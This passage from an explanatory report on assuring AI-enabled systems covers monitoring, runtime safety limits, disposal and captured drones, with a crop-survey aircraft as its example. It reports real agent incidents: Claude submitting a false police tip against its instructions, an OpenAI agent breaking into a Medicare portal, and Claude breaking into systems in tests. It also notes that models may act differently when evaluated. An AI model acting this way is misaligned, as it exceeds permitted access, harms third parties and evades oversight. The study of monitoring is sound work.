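Testers can also look for problems instead of waiting for monitoring to reveal them. The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after the military has accepted them, because earlier tests often can't cover every use and many of the worst failures are very rare. It wants regular trials in realistic conditions, including difficult ones, as well as red teams and monitoring of logs, telemetry and users' comments. It concedes that this requires staff and equipment for as long as the system is in service, and that tests can interrupt normal work.

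The survey company could run such a trial with dummies for half a day each month. It knows where it put each dummy, so it already knows the right answer. Suppose the aircraft fails to stop in time for 1 dummy in 100 when its lens is clean and 1 in 5 when dust has scratched the lens. Ten runs would have about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one failure with the scratched lens, and about 10 percent with the clean one. A failure would justify another ten runs that afternoon.

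A dummy trial can reveal only faults that somebody thought to test for, but monitoring data can suggest further tests. If a late stop in July involved a picker bent double over a crate, the August trial should include a dummy in that position. The department similarly wants testers to keep updating their test data as conditions and threats change.

### Two late discoveries

The best recent evidence on how long it takes to notice problems comes from software agents, which are AI programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. Developers can record almost everything these agents do, which is more than a manufacturer can record about a small aircraft in use.

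On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page seeking information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as if it might have information. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", according to an AFP report in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

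A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian government body and failed. It then turned to another body, which runs a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved public and non-public data. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model that was still in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

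The dates for the false tip come from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The dates for the Australian breach are in local time and come from documents the government gave to parliament, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

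| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The developer finds it in its records | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| The developer tells the organisation affected | 7 October, 9 days after that | 10 September, at least 29 days after that |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

In both cases the developer already had a record of what had happened, and most of the delay came before anyone identified it. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs, then took another month to write to the agency. Its email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of it nine days after the email.

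Discovering problems late also conflicts with privacy, because it depends on keeping old logs. A company with pictures of farm workers might want to delete its logs after 30 days. If Anthropic had done so, it would have had no record of the tip by September.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how the company searched transcripts for incidents. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed these cases in July. In August, staff preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude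 reviewed those. This search found all four known cases again and no others as serious.

That is a sensible way to check a monitor, but four cases is a small sample. If a search finds all four known incidents, we can be 95 percent confident only that it catches at least 47 percent of similar incidents (0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05). All four came from tests built by the same partner, so other kinds of incident may be harder to catch. Anthropic published these results 19 days before it found the police tip. It considers the tip and similar cases much less severe, and reports in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that those it has identified did little real harm. Still, a search for break-ins can easily miss a false statement on a public form.

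Two incidents cannot establish a typical delay. They are known because the companies found and disclosed them, and nobody can measure the delay for an incident that has been logged but not yet noticed. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and both incidents made the news. Neither involved a machine that could hit someone. Still, they suggest that 30 days is an optimistic guess for a small aircraft maker with worse records and fewer staff.

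### When the clock starts

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's office at the act's signing, so both deadlines depend on what the developer knows.

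If these deadlines had applied to the two agent incidents, Anthropic's nine-day delay would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's three-day deadline, and OpenAI's 29-day delay would have missed both. Neither deadline would have included the 72 and 54 days that passed before the developers knew about the incidents. If a developer takes 72 days to find an incident, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three shortens the longest lawful delay from 87 days to 75. A developer that searches its logs once a year could report an incident eleven months after it happened and still comply with either law.

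California's law probably would not have covered these incidents anyway. Its definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers report to the state's emergency services office, so a police force or a health agency might still not be told, although a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law applies to the maker of a crop-survey aircraft, because it does not develop frontier models.

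A deadline can instead run from the event, as in Part 107 of the American aviation rules, which gives the pilot of a small uncrewed aircraft ten days from the flight to report a serious injury. This works because a pilot normally knows at once that somebody is hurt. Punishing a developer for not reporting something it had no reasonable means of seeing would be unfair, and might encourage companies to keep fewer records. A better rule for software agents might pair the deadline with a duty to search the logs at least every week or two, so that ignorance of an event could not delay a report for long.

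For the survey aircraft, the useful reports are about near misses, which Part 107's reporting rule does not cover. The maker and its customers would have to agree on a definition of a near miss, or their counts could not be combined. Rao and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents already have this problem because each uses its own criteria.

### Cost, false alarms and false comfort

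Monitoring costs money every year a system is in use, and a small operator may get little for it. The company with 2,000 flights a year would wait six years for its own outcome test to detect a doubling. It would do better to spend on monthly dummy trials and on sending its records to a common pool, provided its contract gives it the right to those records. The Department of Defense expects early detection to save money on later repairs and upgrades, which seems likely, but it does not estimate the saving.

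False alarms are a more awkward problem, because they make the real ones easier to ignore. If a monitor checks all 600 images from each flight and wrongly flags 1 image in 10,000, it produces a false alarm on about 6 percent of flights, or 116 a day for a fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day. If the fleet also has two real failures a day and the monitor catches both, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real, and the person who receives them will soon stop opening them.

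AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. If a person spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first filter picked out, reviewing them all would take about 85 working years. Some of the review must therefore be automated, but the reviewing model may miss the same things as the model under review. People can check for this by reading a small random sample of the transcripts it dismissed. On the aircraft, the company could alert someone only when there are two signs of trouble, such as a late stop and a disagreement between the cameras. That would sharply reduce false alarms but miss failures that show only one sign.

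Attackers have reason to steal the monitoring data. Images in which the detector missed someone could show them much of how to hide from it, and flight logs reveal which farms are unattended and when. An intruder who can alter the records could also hide an attack, or invent near misses until the company grounds its fleet. These risks are good reasons to encrypt the logs, store the failure images separately, and let aircraft add records but not change old ones. They are weaker reasons for not collecting the data, since an attacker may find the detector's weakness anyway, and the company would not find it without the data.

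Assessors should worry most that a maker may promise monitoring as an excuse for testing too little. The maker's position has some merit, because detecting faults faster does reduce the amount of testing that makes sense before an update. The case for monitoring is stronger for AI agents because, as Rao and colleagues point out, some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently in use. But outcome monitoring detects a doubled failure rate only after about 24 breaches, and a maker that could have found the same fault by testing with dummies has used farm workers instead. Makers can rely less on outcome monitoring when the harm is more serious.

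An assessor can ask the maker to prove how quickly its monitoring works before giving credit for it. The assessor might add a few recordings of staged breaches to the ordinary logs, without warning, and measure how long the person with authority to restrict flights takes to act. If she acts within three days, the maker can claim a three-day response time in its assurance case. If no report of the breaches has reached her after a month, the maker should test its updates as thoroughly as it would if there were no monitoring.

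## Automatic safety limits while the system runs

A company that acts on its monitoring data within three days can protect next week's pickers, but protecting a picker who is in front of the aircraft now requires an onboard mechanism that works in fractions of a second. In runtime assurance, a simpler, separately verified mechanism monitors the system as it runs and overrides it at a safety limit.

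The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. A deterministic wrapper always responds the same way to the same measurements, which makes it much easier to test than a learned detector.

### From 35 metres to a standstill

The best-known design, called Simplex, has four parts:

- The complex controller does the job. On the survey aircraft, this is the learned detector and the planner.
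- The monitor checks how close the aircraft is to the safety limit.
- The backup controller does something simple and safe, such as stopping.
- The switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

Suppose the maker sells a faster model that flies at 15 metres per second and brakes harder than the one in the assurance case. Half a second passes between a measurement and the start of braking, and the aircraft then slows by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

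(speed × delay) + speed² / (2 × braking)

which comes to (15 × 0.5) + 225/10, or 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. The backup must take over before an obstacle is that close. The maker adds 5 metres for errors and sets the limit at 35.

Now suppose the detector misses a dead tree. The monitor has its own laser rangefinder, which measures the distance to whatever is ahead without identifying it.

1. The detector reports nothing, so the planner orders the aircraft straight on at 15 metres per second.
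2. The rangefinder measures 36.5 metres, and the monitor does nothing. A tenth of a second later it measures 35 metres, and the monitor triggers the switch.
3. The switch blocks the planner's commands and passes on the backup's order to stop. During the half-second delay, the aircraft flies another 7.5 metres.
4. The aircraft brakes for three seconds over 22.5 metres and stops 5 metres from the tree.
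5. It hovers there until the operator has looked at the camera picture and released the switch.

The last step matters because the detector still hasn't found the tree. If the switch returned control as soon as the aircraft was safe, the planner would order it forward and the backup would stop it, over and over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call a switch that waits for a release condition "latched". They also describe an alternative to switching, in which a filter changes the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires. The aircraft would slow smoothly as it neared the tree, but the filter needs more computing power and is harder to design.

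### Changing the detector behind a fixed limit

If the maker retrains the detector, the brakes, the rangefinder and the arithmetic stay the same, so the aircraft should still stop 5 metres from the tree, however bad the new detector is. In general, if the limit holds whatever the learned part does, the maker can change the learned part without having to justify the safety claim again. Hobbs and colleagues make this argument and add that the safety check gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. This would greatly help a maker whose updates keep undermining its old test results. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that the backup restricts the learned controller's authority to times when the conditions for safety hold, but does not make that controller verifiable.

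The argument is valid only if engineers can define the limit, the monitor can detect the hazard, and the aircraft can reach a safe state.

The limit has to exclude every state from which the backup could not recover, as well as collisions themselves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can't avoid it. Whether the backup can recover depends on speed and braking as well as distance. At 20 metres per second, the survey aircraft would need 50 metres to stop. If a tailwind reduced its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it would need almost 36 metres even at 15 metres per second, and would hit the tree at low speed.

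Under the assurance case, the aircraft must also stop 30 metres short of a person, so the backup would have to take over at 60 metres, plus any margin. But a rangefinder can't distinguish a kneeling picker from a row of cabbages, and an aircraft flying at ten metres would pass over both. A monitor that could recognise the picker would probably need another learned detector, which would have its own failures. The maker could instead enforce a boundary around a field that someone has checked is empty. That limit is easy to define, but it doesn't protect anyone who enters the field after the check.

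The monitor must also detect the hazard when the complex controller doesn't. If both used the forward camera, low sun could blind both, and the backup would never receive the order to stop. Two copies of the same software would be little better. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components, and that different algorithms or sensors share fewer failures. The laser doesn't depend on daylight, but thick dust could block both it and the camera.

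A monitor should therefore check its own sensors too. The F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system does not intervene if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The survey aircraft has no pilot to fall back on as the F-16 does, so a failed rangefinder should make it slow down or land.

Finally, the backup needs a safe state to put the system in. A small aircraft that can hover can stop in mid-air, but this is no longer safe if its battery runs low or a tractor drives towards it. In the 3.5 seconds that the aircraft takes to stop, a tractor moving at 5 metres per second covers another 17.5 metres, and it may not stop when the aircraft does. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so their designers may have them fly in a safe circle instead. A driverless car can stop safely in a car park but not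 on a railway crossing.

### A limit that sometimes fails

No real limit holds every time, so the learned part still affects the risk. The rate of accidents that the backup is meant to prevent is

(share of flights on which the backup must act) × (chance that it fails when it must act)

Suppose the backup fails once in 1,000 takeovers. If the old detector makes a takeover necessary on 1 flight in 1,000, the accident rate is 1 in a million flights. If a new detector makes one necessary on 1 flight in 20, the rate rises to 1 in 20,000, fifty times as high, even though the backup is unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. The maker should count takeovers after every update and treat a sharp rise as a reason to withdraw the update.

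This still saves a lot of testing. By the 3/*n* rule, the maker needs about 3,000 staged takeovers without a failure to support the figure of 1 in 1,000. At 200 a day, that takes 15 days, and the maker doesn't have to repeat them for a new detector unless it brings the aircraft to the limit in new ways, such as at higher speeds or in tight turns. The XQ-58A's limiters had a gap of this kind, because they would have allowed dangerous combinations of individually safe commands.

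The backup and the switch have to be simple enough to verify, or the system's safety still depends on parts the maker can't verify. However, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. The paper proves the design safe and applies it to groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes give unsafe commands, but the aircraft don't collide. The design's safety depends on the checks, which still need accurate measurements and a correct model of how the aircraft flies.

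### Twelve saves

The best evidence from real use comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

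The system constantly predicts the path that an automatic pull-up would follow and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system takes control. According to Air Force Magazine, it acts when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, too little for a pilot to recover unaided. Six earlier systems on the F-16 only warned the pilot, and the programme's manager said they had not changed the accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

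Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, and says that it operates on more than 600 F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of those accidents. In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.18 percent in conditions like those of the tests.

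Lockheed Martin and the laboratory developed the system together, so neither is a neutral judge of it. The saves are still persuasive, because the system waits until a pilot could hardly escape without it. A success rate can't be calculated from the saves alone, because it also requires a count of the times the system should have acted and didn't.

Auto GCAS meets the argument's conditions unusually well because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and there is normally safe air above it. However, a pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft, so the laboratory's separate system for avoiding such collisions chooses from nine manoeuvres. A stored map would also miss a newly built mast. The complex controller in the F-16 is a human pilot, so the saves show that a backup can rescue an aircraft from its controller's mistakes. They do not show that it can do so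 for every kind of mistake that learned software makes.

Some evidence about learned controllers comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. An official quoted by AFRL said that the aircraft's "safety trip system" let the team update an AI pilot and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, in a programme that included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. This is good evidence that limits make rapid changes practical, but much weaker evidence about the accident rate. Even 21 flights without a safety problem could rule out only a rate above about 1 in 7 flights.

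### A safe flight that surveys nothing

An aircraft that stops for every shadow may never hit anything, but it won't finish a survey. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly argues that safety limits alone can't justify using AI. If the limits make every possible output safe, a random number generator behind them would be just as safe as the AI.

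Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured this gap in simulation. A car had to pass checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They inserted faults into its high-level commands, such as an order to skip a checkpoint, and ran each design 108 times:

| Design | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
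|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex safety layer | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor that checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% |
| Monitor that also predicts whether the mission can still succeed | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex layer responded to dangers such as collisions, as its designers intended. It never intervened when a checkpoint was skipped, because skipping one is not dangerous. The third design detected many faults but often acted too late to save the mission. Tsai and Hariri designed both the faults and the monitor that did best against them, so the 73 percent may overstate that monitor's performance. The Simplex layer's failure is more reliable evidence because it follows from what the layer measures. An assessor who accepts the survey aircraft's safety limit must therefore still test whether the aircraft can finish its job with each new detector.

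### Three monitors for a nuclear site

A nuclear site needs limits on many things besides distance. Adelard divides the monitors for an AI component into three kinds, each with its own weakness:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example on the survey aircraft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are within the range known to be safe | Light and wind | The range is hard to define for complex inputs such as images |
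| Health | Signs of uncertainty inside the AI component | The detector's confidence scores | It usually depends on the component it is checking |
| Behaviour | Whether outputs stay within safe bounds | Speed and distance from the field's edge | Nobody can list every wrong output, and tight bounds lose some of the benefit of AI |

Adelard warns against treating a confidence score as a probability and against relying heavily on monitors to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It also distinguishes the region where a system is safe from the region where it works well, and says normal operation should stay inside both. At dusk, for example, the survey aircraft might still stop in time to avoid every tree but take photographs too dark to use.

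When a monitor finds a problem, Adelard expects the system to hand over to a person in most cases, because if a conventional program could do the AI's job, the AI would be unnecessary. Handing over to a person is too slow for the survey aircraft, which would fly 75 metres in the five seconds an operator might need to understand the situation. The backup can act in time because its task is much simpler than the AI's. It only has to stop the aircraft, and the operator can then decide what to do next.

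### What the limits cost

The Department of Defense lists five drawbacks of runtime assurance: a more complex system, heavy computing demands, the work of defining a safety boundary and checking it in real time, the delay from observing software as it runs, and extra verification. Some of these directly reduce safety. For example, if the monitor shares a computer with the planner and adds 0.2 seconds to the response, the aircraft needs another 3 metres to stop.

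Hobbs and colleagues add that the extra parts can fail and give attackers more targets. Someone could stop the survey aircraft at will by holding up a large board. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, or where a failure would not matter much.

Unnecessary interventions can be the most damaging, because they give users a reason to switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The survey company would also be tempted to switch off its limit. If a 300-metre crop row has a hedge at each end, a 35-metre limit puts 70 metres of it out of reach at full speed. The maker could reduce this loss by making the limit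 depend on speed. At 5 metres per second the aircraft needs only 5 metres to stop, so with the same 5-metre margin it would miss 20 metres of the row, but the survey would take longer.

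## Disposal, loss and capture

The rangefinder and the backup controller protect people only while the aircraft is flying. Once the survey company scraps an aircraft or loses one behind a wood, most of the remaining risk lies in the data stored on it and in the detector it shares with aircraft still in use.

*System Disposal and Retirement*, an entry in the online reference work SEBoK, quotes a systems engineering handbook that defines disposal as permanently ending the use of part of a system and dealing with any hazardous waste. This definition fits the aircraft's battery better than its detector, because crushing the aircraft destroys only one copy of the detector, and every other aircraft of the same version carries an identical one.

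In a planned retirement, the owner chooses the date and still has the aircraft, its records and its passwords. When approval is withdrawn, a regulator or the company's own safety manager abruptly forbids further flights, perhaps after an injury, even though the aircraft still work and customers still want surveys. The company should lock the aircraft away without wiping them, because investigators will want to examine them and the company may hope to repair them and regain approval. In a loss or capture, the owner no longer controls the aircraft and may not know who does. Because the company cannot examine an aircraft it no longer has, it has to work out before the first flight what a stranger could learn from it.

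### What outlives the aircraft

| What remains | How someone could misuse it | Who may need it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that hold what the detector learned | To find ways of hiding people from every aircraft with that detector | Investigators who want to rerun the detector after an accident |
| Training data | To identify farm workers, or see which postures the detector rarely met | Engineers tracing a fault to missing or mislabelled images |
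| Flight logs and images | To learn which farms are unattended, and when | An injured picker, her lawyer and the company's insurer |
| Credentials, such as radio keys and passwords | To command other aircraft or enter the company's network | Almost nobody |
| Components reused in a successor | To repeat an old attack on the new aircraft | The successor's assessors |

The maker has its own copies of much of this data, and a cloud supplier or repair shop may too. Wiping the aircraft does not delete those copies, so the buyer needs a contract that requires the supplier to help when the aircraft is retired.

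### Faults that pass to a successor

The performance part of a final assessment begins with the old aircraft's known faults, because its successor may share them. The successor can inherit a hand-written planner and its assumptions about braking. It can also inherit a learned fault, even if the maker trains a new detector from scratch.

Suppose the maker has collected images of 1,000 kneeling pickers from its customers' flights and, to save staff time, labels them with the old detector. The detector finds 400 of the pickers and misses 600, so the new training data have 400 kneeling people marked as people and 600 as bare ground. The successor learns from more wrong examples than right ones, and the extra data may make it worse.

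The company can check for this by saving every recording in which the old detector missed someone and running the new detector on them. Suppose the new one misses 5 percent of people in ordinary images but 50 percent of those the old one missed. That alone doesn't prove it inherited the fault, because people half hidden by leaves are hard for any detector to find. But if a third detector, trained without the old labels or weights, misses only 20 percent of the same people, inheritance probably explains much of the difference. Like all test data, these recordings have to stay out of the training set.

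The assessment should also establish whether people can manage without the aircraft. An agronomist on foot can inspect perhaps two fields a day, so inspecting 200 fields in ten working days takes ten agronomists. A company that kept only three after it bought the aircraft could inspect 60 fields, and disease might spread unnoticed in the other 140. The company could discover this shortage by grounding its aircraft for a fortnight while the aircraft still work.

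Whether anyone else can do a system's job affects decisions to withdraw its approval as well as decisions to retire it. If nobody else can, a regulator will hesitate to withdraw a faulty machine. Withdrawing a bomb-disposal robot may put soldiers back beside the bomb, so the regulator has to compare the robot's faults with that danger.

### One lost aircraft and 199 others

The company needs to know what someone could learn from the hardware. The storage card may hold photographs of farms and workers, and the radio may hold a key that other aircraft accept. The computer holds the detector, and the Department of Defense lists reverse engineering and model discovery among the threats to AI systems in use.

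A thief who can read the detector's weights can mount a white-box attack. She can test millions of printable patterns on her home computer, where the company can't monitor her failed attempts. A pattern that hides a person from the stolen aircraft should also hide one from the other 199 aircraft in the fleet, because they all run the same detector. Stealing a conventional aircraft can also expose a shared weakness, but a learned detector may have many weaknesses that its maker has never found.

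The fleet's size also makes a loss likely. If each of 200 aircraft has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a year, the company's chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A threat assessment should therefore treat a captured aircraft as something to expect.

Credentials are easier to protect than the detector. If each aircraft has its own radio key, the company can cancel the missing one's key within minutes and the rest can keep flying. If they all share a key, the thief may be able to command the whole fleet. A weakness in the detector takes longer to fix because the company has to train and test a replacement. Until that is ready, it can only restrict flights or accept the risk. Giving different aircraft different detectors would limit the damage, but every detector would need its own evidence.

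Encrypting the detector's weights helps if the key isn't stored beside them. The operator could load the key before each flight into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Someone who found the aircraft with a flat battery would then have only encrypted data. Encryption protects less well against someone who captures the aircraft while it is still running, because the aircraft has to decrypt the weights to use them.

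### How to erase a model

In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the American standards institute NIST divides erasure into three methods. The July 2025 draft defines them as follows:

- Clear: replace or reset the data through the device's normal controls, which protects against simple attempts at recovery.
- Purge: make recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
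- Destroy: make recovery equally infeasible and the device unusable.

The usual ways of wiping a disk may not work on the survey aircraft. Damaged storage can't be overwritten, and overwriting can miss spare areas of flash memory, the kind used in storage cards. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that even bending a device or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

Cryptographic erase is faster. The owner encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key, which typically takes a fraction of a second however much data there is. The draft advises against relying on this method if sensitive data reached the device before encryption was switched on. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives, so the owner has to know where every backup of the key is. The final version, issued in September 2025, keeps guidance on cryptographic erase but replaces the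 details of other techniques with references to outside standards (NIST, 2025).

The Department of Defense's AI cybersecurity guide applies this kind of erasure to models. It says disposal must account for a model's data, weights, test results, software containers and web applications, and for the underlying computers. It relies on destroying encryption keys for data in the cloud and refers to a National Security Agency manual for storage devices. The main risk it identifies is that sensitive material could reach an adversary, because AI systems gather so much data in one place.

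### What to keep

That concern favours erasing everything, but the same material can show who was responsible for an injury. Suppose an aircraft hits a picker and she sues two years later, after the company has wiped the aircraft and deleted the detector. The company can no longer show whether the detector missed her or the brakes failed. A later assessor also could not compare a new detector with the last one that was fully assessed.

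The department's list includes test results, which such an assessor would particularly want. "Account for" need not mean "destroy", but the two paragraphs on decommissioning don't specify what to keep or for how long. Chandramouli and Hibbard are more careful, strongly advising owners to consult privacy and records officials before erasing anything. They also note that American federal agencies may destroy official records only through procedures set by law.

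NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) treats archiving designated information and disposing of unwanted information as separate tasks. It also calls for rules on who may retrieve and use archived versions of a system. A data guidebook from DISA, the agency that runs many of the Pentagon's networks, similarly gives retention and disposal separate phases. For the survey company, the division might look like this:

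- Credentials: cancel and erase them on the day the aircraft leaves service.
- Storage on the aircraft: erase it once someone has copied the records worth keeping and checked that the copies open.
- Weights, test results and the assurance case: keep one encrypted copy of each version that flew, offline, with the software needed to run it.
- Recordings of injuries, near misses and known faults: keep them until legal claims have expired and assessors have tested the successor.
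- Routine images: delete them on a fixed schedule, apart from a small random sample.

An outside body could hold the archive, so that a maker facing a lawsuit couldn't discard the evidence. The archived weights remain useful to an attacker for as long as anyone, including later customers, flies aircraft that use that detector, so keeping them for a long time requires strong protection.

The company can also encrypt each farm's images with a separate key, so that it can erase one farm's images by destroying that farm's key. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept such partial erasure but prefer to erase the whole device, because data may have spilled into areas that the key doesn't cover.

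Logs are easier to protect from thieves than the detector is. The aircraft can encrypt its logs with a public key while the company keeps the private key, which is needed to read them, in a safe. A thief then can't read the logs, but an accident investigator who recovers the card can ask the company to decrypt them. The detector can't be protected this way, because the aircraft has to read the detector's weights to fly. An automatic wipe on losing contact should therefore erase the detector's key but keep the logs, so that a crash that cuts off contact doesn't also erase the record of what happened.

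### Where the guidance is thin

Published guidance on disposing of AI-enabled systems is sparse. The department's guide has two paragraphs on decommissioning in about 47 pages, and its tables of threats and safeguards don't cover disposal. The department also wrote the guide to fit a risk framework that it moved to replace two months later, as Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) reports. ISO's main international standard on system life cycles (2023) has about three pages on its disposal process, out of more than 100.

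Most of the detailed advice concerns keeping stored data confidential. Little of it covers whether a successor repeats its predecessor's faults or whether users can cope without the old system. A captured machine could help someone defeat others like it, but researchers have published little evidence on how often this happens, so assessors have no rate to use in their calculations.

### Drones without antennas

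Some of the few public accounts of what people learn from recovered machines come from war. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage and concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

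| What the investigators reported finding | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them |
| They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars | These computers made the targeting decisions |
| One computer held unencrypted images of the terrain | The drone could use them to stay on course |
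| Its code showed which kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise | The drone that killed the three people had chosen its own final target |

The claims about the hardware are well supported. The Insider reports that journalists photographed the computers in two wrecks and that Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what they were. The account of the code, however, comes from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

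The last inference is the least certain. A drone flying to a fixed point would need no antenna either, and code shows what a drone could do, not necessarily what it did that day. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its intended target, so the point of impact is inconclusive. The published investigation did not show that drone's wreckage. A log of the detector's output in the final seconds would be much better evidence.

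Other recoveries require the same caution. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. The agency lists recovered components in a public catalogue, so many people besides those who found a weapon can learn from it.

Leaving the drone's computer unencrypted was a security failure for Russia, whether or not the drone chose its own target. If the specialists read the code correctly, Ukraine now knows what these drones look for and could try covering fuel tanks or setting out decoys. Russia could not have erased the computers remotely, because the drones had no antennas to receive the order. Designers of such drones have to decide in advance when the computer should erase itself, and they can't count on the warhead to destroy it.
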